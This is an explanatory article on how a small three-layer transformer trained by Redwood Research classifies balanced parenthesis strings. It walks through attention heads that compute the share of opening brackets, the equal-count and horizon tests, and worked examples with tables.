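# How small transformers trained to classify balanced parentheses work

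## What is the task, and which network was taken apart?

A string of round brackets is balanced when every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and no opening bracket is left open. For example, `(()())` is balanced and `())(()` is not. Compilers and text editors run this check constantly, and a beginner can write it in a few lines of code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on many strings labelled balanced or unbalanced. They don't give it a rule, and after training they try to work out from its weights what rule it has learned.

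The best-studied of these networks comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues explain in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that Redwood chose an easy problem because a task with a short algorithmic solution makes it easier to reason about what the network might be computing, so researchers can focus on finding and checking a complete explanation. They acknowledge that large language models pose additional difficulties. An easy task still doesn't make the network's method obvious. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, arena-in-12-weeks' study companion to an AI safety course, points out that a model can match every label while using a different method from the one its examiners expected.

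### The two conditions

The usual program reads the string from left to right and keeps a running count, called the elevation, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. A string is balanced exactly when its elevation never drops below zero and ends at zero.

A checker must test both conditions. The string `((` has elevations 1 and 2, so it never goes below zero, but it ends with two brackets still open. The string `)(` has elevations −1 and 0. It has as many opening as closing brackets, but its closing bracket comes first and has nothing to match.

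Counting alone is a poor test of balance, because only 1 in m + 1 of the strings with m opening and m closing brackets is balanced. Any unbalanced string with equal counts must reach an elevation of −1 somewhere. Flipping every bracket after the first such place gives a string with m − 1 opening and m + 1 closing brackets. The step is reversible, because any string with two surplus closing brackets must also reach −1, and flipping every bracket after the first place it does so restores equal counts. There are therefore as many unbalanced strings with equal counts as there are strings with m − 1 opening and m + 1 closing brackets, and that number is m/(m + 1) of the equal-count total. The remaining 1/(m + 1) are balanced, which is 5 strings out of 20 for six brackets and 1 in 21 for forty.

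Mathematicians call balanced strings Dyck words, a term also used in *Patterning* (2026), which reuses the task. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies networks whose training data didn't distinguish between counting parentheses and fully checking that they balance. It calls the first the Equal-Count rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second the Nested rule, which accepts only balanced strings.

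### The same conditions, read from the right

Redwood's network does not appear to keep a running count. On Chan and colleagues' account it works with shares, and it takes them from the right-hand end of the string. Number the brackets 1 to n from the left. The open proportion p_i is the share of opening brackets among positions i to n. In these terms the two conditions become two tests:

- the equal-count test: p_1 = 1/2, so that half of the whole string is opening brackets;
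- the horizon test: p_i ≤ 1/2 for every i, so that no stretch running to the end of the string has more opening than closing brackets.

It takes one line of algebra to connect this with elevation. Let E be the final elevation, e the elevation just before position i, and L the number of brackets from position i to the end. Those L brackets raise the elevation from e to E, so among them the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by E − e, and

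p_i = 1/2 + (E − e) / 2L.

If the counts are equal, E is zero and the formula becomes p_i = 1/2 − e/2L. The share then exceeds one half exactly when the elevation before position i is negative, so checking every share is equivalent to checking every elevation.

The table works through the two strings from the opening paragraph.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
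| Elevation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Open proportion | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbalanced string | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Elevation | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open proportion | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | **2/3** | 1/2 | 0 |

In `(()())`, the share of opening brackets, counted from the right, starts at 0 and stays below 1/2 until the whole string is included, when it equals 1/2. In `())(()`, the share is 0 for the last bracket and 1/2 for the last two. The last three, `(()`, include two opening brackets, so the share is 2/3 and the horizon test fails. Because the string has three brackets of each kind, the extra opening bracket in the last three positions means there is an extra closing bracket in the first three, so the elevation after position 3 is −1.

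This unbalanced string is hard to classify because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, starts with an opening bracket, and fails the horizon test only at position 4. A network that classifies it correctly for the right reason has to examine the share at every position, or at least have some way to detect a single bad one.

With unequal counts the two forms can disagree. The elevation of `))` immediately drops below zero, but both its shares are 0, so the string passes the horizon test. arena-in-12-weeks gives the opposite case, `(()(()`, whose elevation stays positive throughout although its last three brackets have a share of 2/3. The disagreement doesn't affect the classification, since a string with unequal counts has already failed the equal-count test.

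Redwood's text misstates the horizon test in one place. Chan and colleagues correctly define the test as requiring a proportion of at most 0.5 at every position, but then write that a string fails "if the proportion is less than 0.5 at any point". This should say "more than 0.5". Under the misprinted version, `(()())` would fail at five of its six positions.

The open proportion could be calculated from either end of the string. Chan and colleagues suggest that the network learned to start from the right because it gives its answer at the left-hand end, next to the first bracket, where the proportion covers the whole string.

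A balanced string must also begin with an opening bracket. This follows from the two conditions, because if a string starts with a closing bracket, the running count is −1 after one step. A programmer would therefore leave out a separate test for the first bracket, but Redwood's network computes one.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in its input. This vector starts as the sum of two others, one representing the symbol at that position and one representing the position itself. Each later part of the network adds its output to these vectors. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can separate it into the contributions of each component.

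Two kinds of component add to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. For each receiving position, the head assigns positive weights that sum to one across the positions it can draw on. It applies a fixed linear map to the vectors at those positions, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. The weights depend on the input. The head computes a "query" vector from the receiving position and a "key" vector from each source position, scores each query-key pair by how well the two vectors line up, and converts the scores into weights. Because the weights sum to one, a head that spreads them evenly over a stretch of brackets computes an average over that stretch, which makes a proportion easier for it to compute than a count.

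The other kind of component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works at each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a few neurons together can turn a graded quantity into a nearly yes-or-no signal. The MLP then weights the neurons' outputs and adds them back into the stream.

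The network applies layer norm before each set of heads, before each MLP, and once more before the final answer. Layer norm shifts and rescales the vector at each position so that its numbers have a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. This helps training but makes the network harder to interpret. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one component's output on the answer depends somewhat on what the others have added.

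The bracket network uses two-way attention, in which every position can draw on every other. Language models that write text use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The bracket network needs two-way attention because its answer comes from a special start token placed before the first bracket, and under causal attention that token could draw only on itself.

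At the end, a linear map turns the start token's vector into two numbers called logits, one for "balanced" and one for "unbalanced". The network predicts the label with the larger logit. The difference between the logits also determines the probability of each label. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A network that always gave both labels a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, while a single mistake made with 99 percent confidence has a loss of 4.6.

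### Redwood's network and its training data

The network has three layers, and each layer has two attention heads followed by an MLP. Researchers name the heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the last layer. The residual stream has 56 dimensions and each MLP has 56 neurons. If the two heads in a layer split the 56 dimensions between them, as is usual, the heads and MLPs contain roughly 56,000 weights in all.

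An input consists of a start token at position 0, up to 40 brackets from position 1 onwards, an end token, and any padding needed to reach 42 tokens. A mask excludes the padding from every attention head's average. The network's vocabulary has five tokens, which are the two brackets and the start, end and padding tokens.

Chan and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 strings. About 92 percent were random strings of even length. The rest were the empty string, strings of odd length, and strings that had fooled other models. If a coin flip decides each bracket, only about 0.6 percent of 40-bracket strings are balanced, so a network could score above 99 percent on them by rejecting everything. The team therefore added balanced strings until they made up about 26 percent of the training set.

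The 26 percent figure seems to conflict with another remark in the same appendix, where Chan and colleagues call the training set class-balanced, which would normally mean that half the strings belong to each class. The figure looks right for the random strings, at least. When Chan and colleagues shuffled the network's answers among those strings, 61 percent still matched the correct label, about what a 26 to 74 split produces by chance (0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.62).

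On the random strings, the trained network is right 99.99 percent of the time. Its loss is 0.0003, the same as if it gave the correct label a probability of 0.9997 every time. Always answering "unbalanced" would score 74 percent on the same strings. Counting brackets would do much better, but it can't distinguish balanced strings from unbalanced ones with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Those unbalanced strings make up about 12 percent of 40-bracket strings generated by coin flips, and a larger share of shorter ones. If Redwood's random strings were anything like coin flips, a network that only counted would have misclassified several percent of them. The trained network misclassifies about one in ten thousand, so it must also use the order of the brackets.

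The figure holds only for random strings. The network does noticeably worse on the tricky ones. Chan and colleagues left those out of their experiments, partly for convenience and partly because it is easier to explain a behaviour that a network actually has. They write that if they repeated the project, they would train only on random strings.

### Where the network came from

Researchers at Redwood Research first analysed the network in unpublished work. They described in words what each head and MLP seemed to do, precisely enough to make testable predictions. In December 2022 they published a write-up in which they turned the description into formal hypotheses and tested them, to demonstrate a new method called causal scrubbing. The bracket network was one of several small systems Redwood was studying at the time. Redwood lists it alongside induction heads (attention heads that continue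 a repeated pattern) and how small language models identify the indirect object of a sentence.

Most people who have studied the network since then have done so through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training course whose curriculum draws partly on Redwood's former bootcamp. One of its exercise sets includes a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network's weights) and guides students through much of the analysis. Redwood ran its own experiments on an in-house software library, so these exercises are the practical way for outsiders to study the network.

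The ARENA checkpoint is almost certainly the network that Redwood studied. Like Redwood's network, the checkpoint described in arena-in-12-weeks has three layers with two heads each, two-way attention, layer norm in the same places, and an answer taken from the start token. In both accounts, head 0.0 measures the brackets, head 2.0 responds mainly to unequal counts, and head 2.1 responds mainly to horizon failures. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a separately trained network whose heads had the same roles would match this numbering only one time in four. An author of ARENA exercises has also mentioned in passing that Redwood had already worked on the bracket classifier.

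This is strong circumstantial evidence, but comparing the two sets of weights would settle the matter. The question has some practical importance because the accounts supply different details. The widths of 56 come from the ARENA checkpoint, while the training data and the 99.99 percent come from Redwood.

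## How does one attention head measure the share of open brackets?

According to Redwood, both tests start from the open proportion, which is the share of opening brackets from a given bracket to the end of the string. Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer, computes it. At each opening bracket, the head averages over the rest of the string and produces a vector that lies almost entirely along one fixed line. The vector's position on that line gives the open proportion.

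As arena-in-12-weeks points out, attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what it writes, so the Redwood team had to examine both.

### Where the head attends

The first layer is the easiest to analyse because, when head 0.0 runs, each vector still reflects only its own token and position. Layer norm doesn't change this, since it treats each position separately. The attention score between two positions therefore depends only on the token and position of the query and the token and position of the key. Two kinds of bracket and 40 positions give 80 possible queries and 80 possible keys, so a table of 6,400 scores covers every pair of brackets in every string the network accepts. Later layers have no such table because their input vectors already carry information from elsewhere in the string.

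The Redwood team found a regularity in these scores. When the query is an opening bracket, the score is about the same whether the key is an opening or a closing bracket. In symbols, for all query positions q and key positions k,

s(open, q, open, k) ≈ s(open, q, close, k).

The softmax converts scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the scores don't depend on the type of the key, neither do the weights. The weights at an opening bracket then depend only on its position and the length of the string, not on whether the other brackets open or close.

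For strings of length 40, the team calculated the expected attention weights at every query position. An opening bracket spreads its attention roughly evenly over itself and all later positions, with less, but still some, on earlier positions.

Weighting both bracket types equally matters because a head that gave opening brackets extra weight would overstate their share. A constant extra weight would do little harm, since later layers could use a threshold other than one half. Extra weight that varied with position would be worse, because two strings with the same share could then produce different results.

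The network had to learn to spread attention evenly to the right. It has no mask to hide earlier brackets, so the head can distinguish left from right only through the position vectors. In the ARENA checkpoint, these are sinusoidal (fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves), according to arena-in-12-weeks. Training can therefore adjust only how the head's query and key maps use them. With finite scores, a softmax weight is never exactly zero, so earlier brackets always get some weight. An earlier bracket gets one-twentieth of the weight of a later one when its score is about 3 lower, since e³ ≈ 20.

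### What the head writes

The fixed linear map that the head applies to each source vector consists of two matrices, called the value matrix and the output matrix. Write x for the starting vector of token t at position i, LN for layer norm, and b for a learned offset. The contribution of that position, before weighting, is

h(t, i) = W_O (W_V · LN(x) + b).

The head outputs the average of these h vectors, weighted by attention. Because h does not depend on the rest of the string, a researcher can compute all 80 bracket vectors in advance.

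These 80 vectors lie close to just two directions. Let h_open be the mean of the opening-bracket vectors over all positions, and h_close the mean of the closing-bracket vectors. The Redwood team compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Every opening-bracket vector has a similarity of at least 0.994 with h_open, and every closing-bracket vector at least 0.995 with h_close, so no vector is much more than six degrees from its mean. A bracket's position, though present in x, therefore has almost no effect on the direction of what the head writes. The two means have a similarity of −0.995, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

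Now suppose the attention at position i is perfectly even over positions i to n. A fraction p of the weight falls on opening brackets, where p is the open proportion p_i, and the rest falls on closing ones. The output is then approximately

p · h_open + (1 − p) · h_close.

Let m be the midpoint of the two vectors, (h_open + h_close)/2, and d half their difference, (h_open − h_close)/2. Since h_open = m + d and h_close = m − d, the output becomes

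m + (2p − 1) · d.

The midpoint m is the same for every string, so everything the head reports about the brackets is in the second term. The Redwood team keeps that term and calls it φ:

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2.

Dropping m introduces little error. If h_open and h_close were exact opposites of equal length, m would be zero. Their cosine similarity of −0.995 does not measure length, but if they are equally long, m is perpendicular to d and about 5 percent as long. The MLP that follows can absorb a small fixed offset into its learned constants.

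The coefficient 2p − 1 is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by the total number of brackets, from position i to the end of the string. It ranges from −1, when those brackets are all closing, to 1, when they are all opening, and is zero when the counts are equal. The unbalanced string `())(()` has opening brackets at positions 1, 4 and 5.

| Position of opening bracket | 1 | 4 | 5 |
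|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch from there to the end | `())(()` | `(()` | `()` |
| Opening and closing brackets | 3 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Open proportion p | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Coefficient 2p − 1 | 0 | **1/3** | 0 |

At position 4, the head gives a third of its attention to each of the last three brackets. The closing bracket's vector cancels that of one opening bracket, leaving a third of the other opening bracket's vector. This positive coefficient of 1/3 marks the horizon failure. In the balanced string `(()())`, the coefficients at the opening brackets are 0, −1/5 and −1/3, and none is positive.

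### Why the network uses an average where a program would count

A transformer has no step within a layer that carries a running count from one symbol to the next. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) note in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that it starts its computation from scratch at each position. Attention weights sum to one, so a head that weights every bracket equally in a stretch of length L gives each a weight of 1/L. Its output is therefore a total divided by L.

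The head's output therefore doesn't show how many brackets are unmatched. The strings `((` and `((((((` have two and six unmatched brackets, but every bracket in both is open, so p = 1 and the coefficient is 1 in each case.

This loss makes some tasks impossible. Bhattamishra and colleagues study balanced strings with a limit on how deeply brackets can nest. A network that reads left to right without position vectors gets the same average after one opening bracket as after ten, so it cannot detect when the limit has been reached. Position vectors remove this obstacle in principle, but the networks the researchers trained with position vectors still did poorly. With a nesting limit of two, one such network handled 74.6 percent of strings correctly at the lengths it was trained on, but only 3.1 percent of longer strings.

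Ordinary balance has no depth limit. Its two tests depend only on whether the surplus of opening brackets is positive, zero or negative, so dividing the surplus by a positive length doesn't change their results.

Researchers had already used this fact to design bracket-checking transformers by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction with the query and key matrices set to zero, which makes all scores equal and the attention even. With opening brackets as +1, closing brackets as −1 and causal attention, the head at position i outputs the elevation divided by i. For `())(()`, it outputs −1/3 at position 3. Head 0.0, which averages from the other end, should produce the same value with the opposite sign, +1/3, at position 4. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) describes a similar head. It assigns each bracket the value 2o − 1, where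 o is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, so the average over a stretch is 2p − 1, the coefficient in φ.

Training can reach the same solution under different conditions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on strings with two types of bracket, where each type must balance separately but the types may cross, as in `([)]`. The networks saw only valid strings and were trained to predict which symbols could legally come next. The researchers then examined the smallest network that generalised well to longer strings. Its attention was uniform, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The correlation between the attention output and depth divided by length was about 0.99.

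This makes it unlikely that the average is a quirk of Redwood's training run. The task was easier for the other networks in one respect, because causal attention already excluded the brackets on one side, while head 0.0 had to learn that exclusion from the position vectors.

Softmax prevents an attention layer from counting exactly with finite parameters. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a single layer that counts one kind of symbol in a string of up to L symbols, with a linear map reading off the answer. The layer can still get within rounding distance of the right count, but only if its parameter vectors grow in proportion to L. Adding layer norm before the attention, with learned scale and offset, does not change that rate. If the layer instead uses the raw scores as weights, without normalizing them, it can count exactly, and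 its parameters need not grow with L.

Each additional symbol changes an average less than the one before. To keep the steps nearly even, the layer must confine all its counts to a short stretch at the start of the range. The difference between consecutive counts there is on the order of 1/L², so the read-out must magnify it by a factor on the order of L².

Checking for balance takes less precision than counting. The head has to distinguish a coefficient of zero from the nearest nonzero value, and the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to 1/L. The comparison is loose, because counting produces a number and checking for balance produces a yes or no, but it suggests why a network would use a share instead of a count.

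### How small the signal gets

The gap is still small at the lengths Redwood used. Flipping one bracket in a balanced string of 40 leaves 21 of one kind and 19 of the other. The open proportion changes from 0.5 to 0.525 or 0.475, and the coefficient changes from 0 to 0.05 or −0.05. The smallest imbalance in a full-length string therefore shifts the coefficient by only one-fortieth of its full range of 2. In a string of six, the same flip changes the coefficient by 1/3.

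Horizon failures can produce even smaller coefficients. For example, a string of 20 opening and 20 closing brackets that begins `())(` has an elevation of −1 just before position 4. The remaining 37 brackets contain 19 opening and 18 closing ones, so the coefficient there is 1/37, or about 0.027.

This dilution also occurs outside bracket tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* cites a 2020 theorem by Hahn that if a transformer's position vectors are bounded and its position-by-position operations are smooth enough, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes any activation by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Layer norm can break this bound by magnifying a very small vector, but it rescales the whole vector, so it cannot magnify one small component on its own when the others are large.

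Because the signal is faint, the head needs to spread its attention evenly. At position 1 of a 40-bracket string, each bracket should receive 2.5 percent of the weight. Suppose the actual weights vary randomly around that figure by 10 percent of its value. In a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the errors largely cancel, and the coefficient is typically off by about 0.016, a third of the smallest imbalance. But if the opening brackets all happened to be at positions with too much weight and the closing brackets at positions with too little, the coefficient would be 0.1, twice the smallest real imbalance, even though the string has none. The Redwood team saw various irregularities in the attention pattern of head 0.0 and expected them to partly explain the network's mistakes.

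### Where the formula applies

The formula for φ covers only queries at opening brackets. The team's finding that scores are independent of the key's type does not apply to queries at closing brackets, so their weights may depend on which brackets the string contains.

In principle, this restriction doesn't make the network less accurate. Counting from the right end of a string, the surplus of opening over closing brackets starts at zero and changes by one at each step. Only an opening bracket can raise it, so if it ever becomes positive, it first does so at an opening bracket. Any string that fails the horizon test therefore fails it at a position where the formula holds. The equal-count test uses position 1, and if that position holds a closing bracket, the first-bracket test already rejects the string.

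The derivation also ignores the start and end tokens, which receive some attention too, but the Redwood team reports that including them makes no noticeable difference to the output. The team used causal scrubbing to test separately whether the later layers rely on the direction of φ.

Attention to earlier brackets is a more serious departure from the formula. It mixes brackets from before position i into what should be an average over the brackets from i onwards, and the team had to correct the open proportion for it. Position 1 has no earlier brackets, so this error doesn't affect the share used in the equal-count test. It does change the shares at later positions, which the horizon test depends on.

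## How does the network turn that share into a verdict?

According to the Redwood team, the network splits the work between two branches after head 0.0. One checks whether the open proportion of the whole string, p_1, equals one half. The other checks whether the open proportion at any position exceeds one half. Both results reach the start token, where the network gives its answer.

| Component | Equal-count branch | Horizon branch |
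|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | writes p_1 at position 1 | writes p_i at every position i |
| MLPs of layers 0 and 1 | produce a signal if p_1 is not 1/2 | produce a signal wherever p_i is above 1/2 |
| Later heads | 1.0 and 2.0 copy the signal from position 1 to the start token | 2.1 attends to the failing positions and writes the result to the start token |

### Testing for equal counts

At position 1, head 0.0 writes the coefficient c = 2p_1 − 1 along its fixed line. The coefficient is zero when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, positive when it has too many opening brackets and negative when it has too many closing ones. The network has to reject the string if the coefficient is either positive or negative.

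A linear map applied directly to c can't do this, because a surplus of opening brackets would push the answer one way and a surplus of closing brackets the other. One kind of unbalanced string would then score as more balanced than a balanced string. Copying c to the start token doesn't help, because a head applies only a linear map to whatever it copies. The network needs a nonlinear step between c and the final map, which the MLPs can provide.

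Two ReLU neurons are enough, because

|c| = ReLU(c) + ReLU(−c).

A string with 21 opening and 19 closing brackets has c = 0.05, so the first neuron outputs 0.05 and the second outputs 0. With 19 opening and 21 closing brackets, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.05. The two outputs add up to 0.05 in both cases, and to 0 only when the counts are equal.

This pair of neurons illustrates what an MLP can do, and nobody has found it in the trained weights. arena-in-12-weeks describes neurons in the ARENA checkpoint that separate zero from nonzero final elevation in a threshold-like way, but it doesn't identify two neurons with these shapes. It also cautions that plots of neuron activity against elevation show an association and don't establish that the network needs those neurons.

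"Threshold-like" suggests something closer to a yes-or-no signal than |c|, which grows with the imbalance. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, a ReLU layer can compute any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces exactly, but it can only approximate a comparison such as "is x zero?", whose answer jumps. That limit does no harm here, because c can't take values arbitrarily close to zero. In a string of n brackets, the smallest nonzero |c| is 2/n if n is even and 1/n if n is odd, so with at most 40 brackets it is never below 1/39. Four neurons can therefore give an exact answer on every string the network accepts:

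40 × [ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − 1/40) + ReLU(−c) − ReLU(−c − 1/40)].

This expression is 0 when c is 0 and 1 whenever |c| is at least 1/40. It too is only an illustration, and it is simpler than the real network, where layer norm rescales the vector before it enters the MLP. The same imbalance can therefore reach the neurons at different strengths in different strings.

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then copy the result from position 1 to the start token. Each layer runs its heads before its MLP, so head 1.0 can use only the output of layer 0's MLP, while head 2.0 can also use the output of layer 1's. If head 1.0 carries a usable result, as the Redwood team found, the network must do at least part of the thresholding in layer 0. arena-in-12-weeks mentions only head 2.0 in its summary of this branch.

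This is the better-supported of the two branches, and arena-in-12-weeks rates it that way too. The Redwood team tested whether heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0's output at position 1, and whether what matters in that output is its component along the fixed line. Both claims held up reasonably well. But the tests covered all the paths between head 0.0 and the later heads together, so they give little evidence about which neurons do the thresholding.

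### Why the network also checks the first bracket

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also carry information about whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The vector at position 1 contains this from the start, as part of its token vector, so a head can copy it from there without any computation over the rest of the string.

On strings such as `)(()`, which has two brackets of each kind but starts with a closing one, head 2.0 pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". It would not do so if it tested only for equal counts. Head 1.0 behaves similarly. The Redwood team therefore describes these heads as carrying one combined check, which a string passes only if it starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

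The first-bracket test is logically redundant, because a string that starts with a closing bracket and has equal counts always fails the horizon test at position 2.

The test may still be useful, because that horizon failure can produce only a weak signal. In a 40-bracket string that starts `)(` and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the coefficient at position 2 is only 1/39, or about 0.026, whereas the identity of the first bracket is available at full strength.

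It also settles a large share of the hard cases. By symmetry, half of all strings with m opening and m closing brackets start with a closing one, and all of those are unbalanced. Since m/(m + 1) of the equal-count strings are unbalanced, the first-bracket test catches a fraction

(1/2) ÷ m/(m + 1) = (m + 1)/2m

of the unbalanced strings that the equal-count test misses. That is 10 out of 15 for strings of six brackets and 52.5 percent for strings of forty. A check on a single token that catches more than half of these strings would lower the loss early in training, before the network had a reliable horizon test. This is a plausible reason for its presence, though the Redwood team did not study how the network developed. Some networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* rely on the first symbol alone when they meet strings of a kind that their training data lacked.

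### Testing every position

The horizon test is one-sided, since a position fails only if its coefficient c_i = 2p_i − 1 is positive. A single neuron computing ReLU(c_i) would output zero at every passing position and a positive number at every failing position. Two neurons could produce a yes-or-no signal, using the first half of the four-neuron formula.

An MLP applies the same weights at every position, so the network has to learn this test only once to run it on all 40 brackets. As a result, neurons that respond to a negative coefficient at position 1, where it means too many closing brackets, also tend to respond to negative coefficients elsewhere, where they are harmless. Later heads can avoid confusing the two cases by reading the equal-count signal only at position 1.

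Head 2.1 has to combine the results from all these positions into one at the start token. The thresholding must come first, because if the head averaged the raw coefficients, strongly negative values at some positions would hide a failure at another. The table compares two strings of ten brackets, assuming that head 0.0 measures every share perfectly.

| String | Balanced? | Largest coefficient | Average coefficient |
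|---|---|---|---|
| `()()()()()` | yes | 0 | −0.18 |
| `())(((()))` | no | 1/7, at position 4 | −0.37 |

The unbalanced string has the lower average, so no cut-off on the average could accept the balanced string and reject the unbalanced one. The largest coefficient separates them correctly.

Thresholding removes the negative values, but an even average would still dilute a failure. One failing position out of 40 would produce one-fortieth of the signal that 40 failures would. With exact arithmetic, even that small signal would be enough, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. The hand-built bracket checker in *The Transformer Cookbook* follows the same steps. Attention computes the running balance, a feed-forward layer (MLP) turns it into an error signal at each position, and a second attention layer gathers the errors.

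### How attention detects a single failure

Head 2.1 avoids most of the dilution by changing where it attends. According to the Redwood team, it attends mostly to the failing positions, and the information it copies from them pushes the answer towards "unbalanced".

The softmax makes this work. Suppose every passing position gets the same attention score and every failing position gets a score higher by s. Exponentiating the scores gives each failing position e^s times the weight of a passing one. If k of the n positions fail, together they receive

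k·e^s / (k·e^s + n − k)

of the attention. The table gives this total for a string of 40 brackets, leaving out the start and end tokens. The values of s are examples, not measurements from the network.

| Score advantage s | No failures | 1 failure | 5 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even attention) | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 74% | 95% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |

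With even attention, the head's output mostly reflects how many positions fail. When failing positions have an advantage of 6, a single failure receives 91 percent of the attention, and 19 more raise the total by less than 9 percentage points. The output is then close to one value if no position fails and close to another if any does, so a single weighted average acts as a logical "or" over 40 inputs.

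The signal from the MLPs affects both the key vector at each position, which determines how much attention the position gets, and what the head copies from there. Both effects are necessary, because without the effect on the keys, a lone failure would be diluted, and without the effect on the copied content, the head would write the same thing wherever it attended.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found similar heads in other bracket networks. These heads consistently attend more to positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones.

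### Combining the branches

The three heads write to the same place, so the residual stream adds up their outputs. A string should count as balanced only if it passes both branches, and a sum can ensure this if failing one branch lowers the score more than passing the other raises it. For example, if each branch added 1 to the balanced-minus-unbalanced score when the string passed and subtracted 3 when it failed, only a string that passed both would have a positive score.

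| | Passes horizon test | Fails horizon test |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes equal-count and first-bracket tests** | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| **Fails either of them** | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 − 3 = −6 |

Only the balanced strings, in the top left cell, get a positive score. If a pass raised the score by as much as a failure lowered it, a string that failed only one branch would score zero, and the network could not reject it without a constant offset that made the score negative.

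The MLP of layer 2 could also combine the branches, because it runs at the start token after heads 2.0 and 2.1 have written there. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, a feed-forward layer can compute any logical function of yes-or-no inputs exactly, including "and". The Redwood team explains the verdict without this step. They treat the direct contributions of heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 to the final answer as the ones that matter, and leave out the MLPs' own contributions at the start token.

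### One string from start to finish

The string `())(()` has three brackets of each kind and starts with an opening one, so the network can reject it only through the horizon branch. If head 0.0 measured every share perfectly, the coefficients for this string would be as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Coefficient 2p − 1 | 0 | −1/5 | 0 | **1/3** | 0 | −1 |
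| Horizon test | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |

1. Head 0.0 writes a coefficient of 0 at position 1 and 1/3 at position 4.
2. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 find nothing wrong at position 1, where the coefficient is zero and the bracket is an opening one. At position 4 the coefficient is positive, so they produce a failure signal.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result from position 1 to the start token. In the illustrative scoring, they add 1 in favour of "balanced".
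4. Head 2.1 attends mainly to position 4. With a score advantage of 6, that position gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 99 percent, of the attention over the brackets. The head subtracts almost 3.
5. The total is about −2, so the larger logit is the one for "unbalanced".

For the balanced string `(()())`, step 3 would be the same. None of its coefficients is positive, so no position would attract head 2.1. The head would then add 1, bringing the total to 2.

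The formula for head 0.0 covers only opening brackets, so the table's entries at positions 2, 3 and 6 show what an ideal averaging head would write. The trace doesn't depend on these entries as long as none of them causes a false alarm.

### Correcting the share for attention to earlier brackets

The trace also omits head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets. The Redwood team defined an adjusted open proportion to correct for this.

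Take a position q in a string of n brackets. Call positions 1 to q − 1 the prefix and positions q to n the suffix, and let p_prefix and p_suffix be the share of opening brackets in each. Here p_suffix is the ordinary open proportion p_q. Suppose head 0.0 gives a total weight of b to the prefix, spread evenly, and the remaining 1 − b to the suffix, also spread evenly. The adjusted open proportion is

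p_adj = b · p_prefix + (1 − b) · p_suffix.

The Redwood team calculated b for each position and string length from the head's attention pattern. At position 1 there is no prefix, so b = 0 and the adjusted share equals the true one. At every later position, the team found that

b < (q − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is the weight the prefix would get if the head attended evenly to the whole string. So the condition means that each bracket in the suffix gets more weight than each bracket in the prefix.

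This is all the equal-count strings need. For them, the adjusted horizon test (p_adj ≤ 1/2) gives the same result as the true one (p_suffix ≤ 1/2) at every position. The proof compares two weighted averages of the same pair of numbers:

p_1 = ((q − 1)/n) · p_prefix + (1 − (q − 1)/n) · p_suffix

p_adj = b · p_prefix + (1 − b) · p_suffix.

- Because b is smaller than (q − 1)/n, p_adj gives more weight to the suffix than p_1 does. So p_adj > p_1 exactly when p_suffix > p_prefix.
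- Equal counts mean that p_1 = 1/2. An average of two numbers lies between them, so p_suffix > p_prefix exactly when p_suffix > 1/2.
- Putting these together, p_adj > 1/2 exactly when p_suffix > 1/2.

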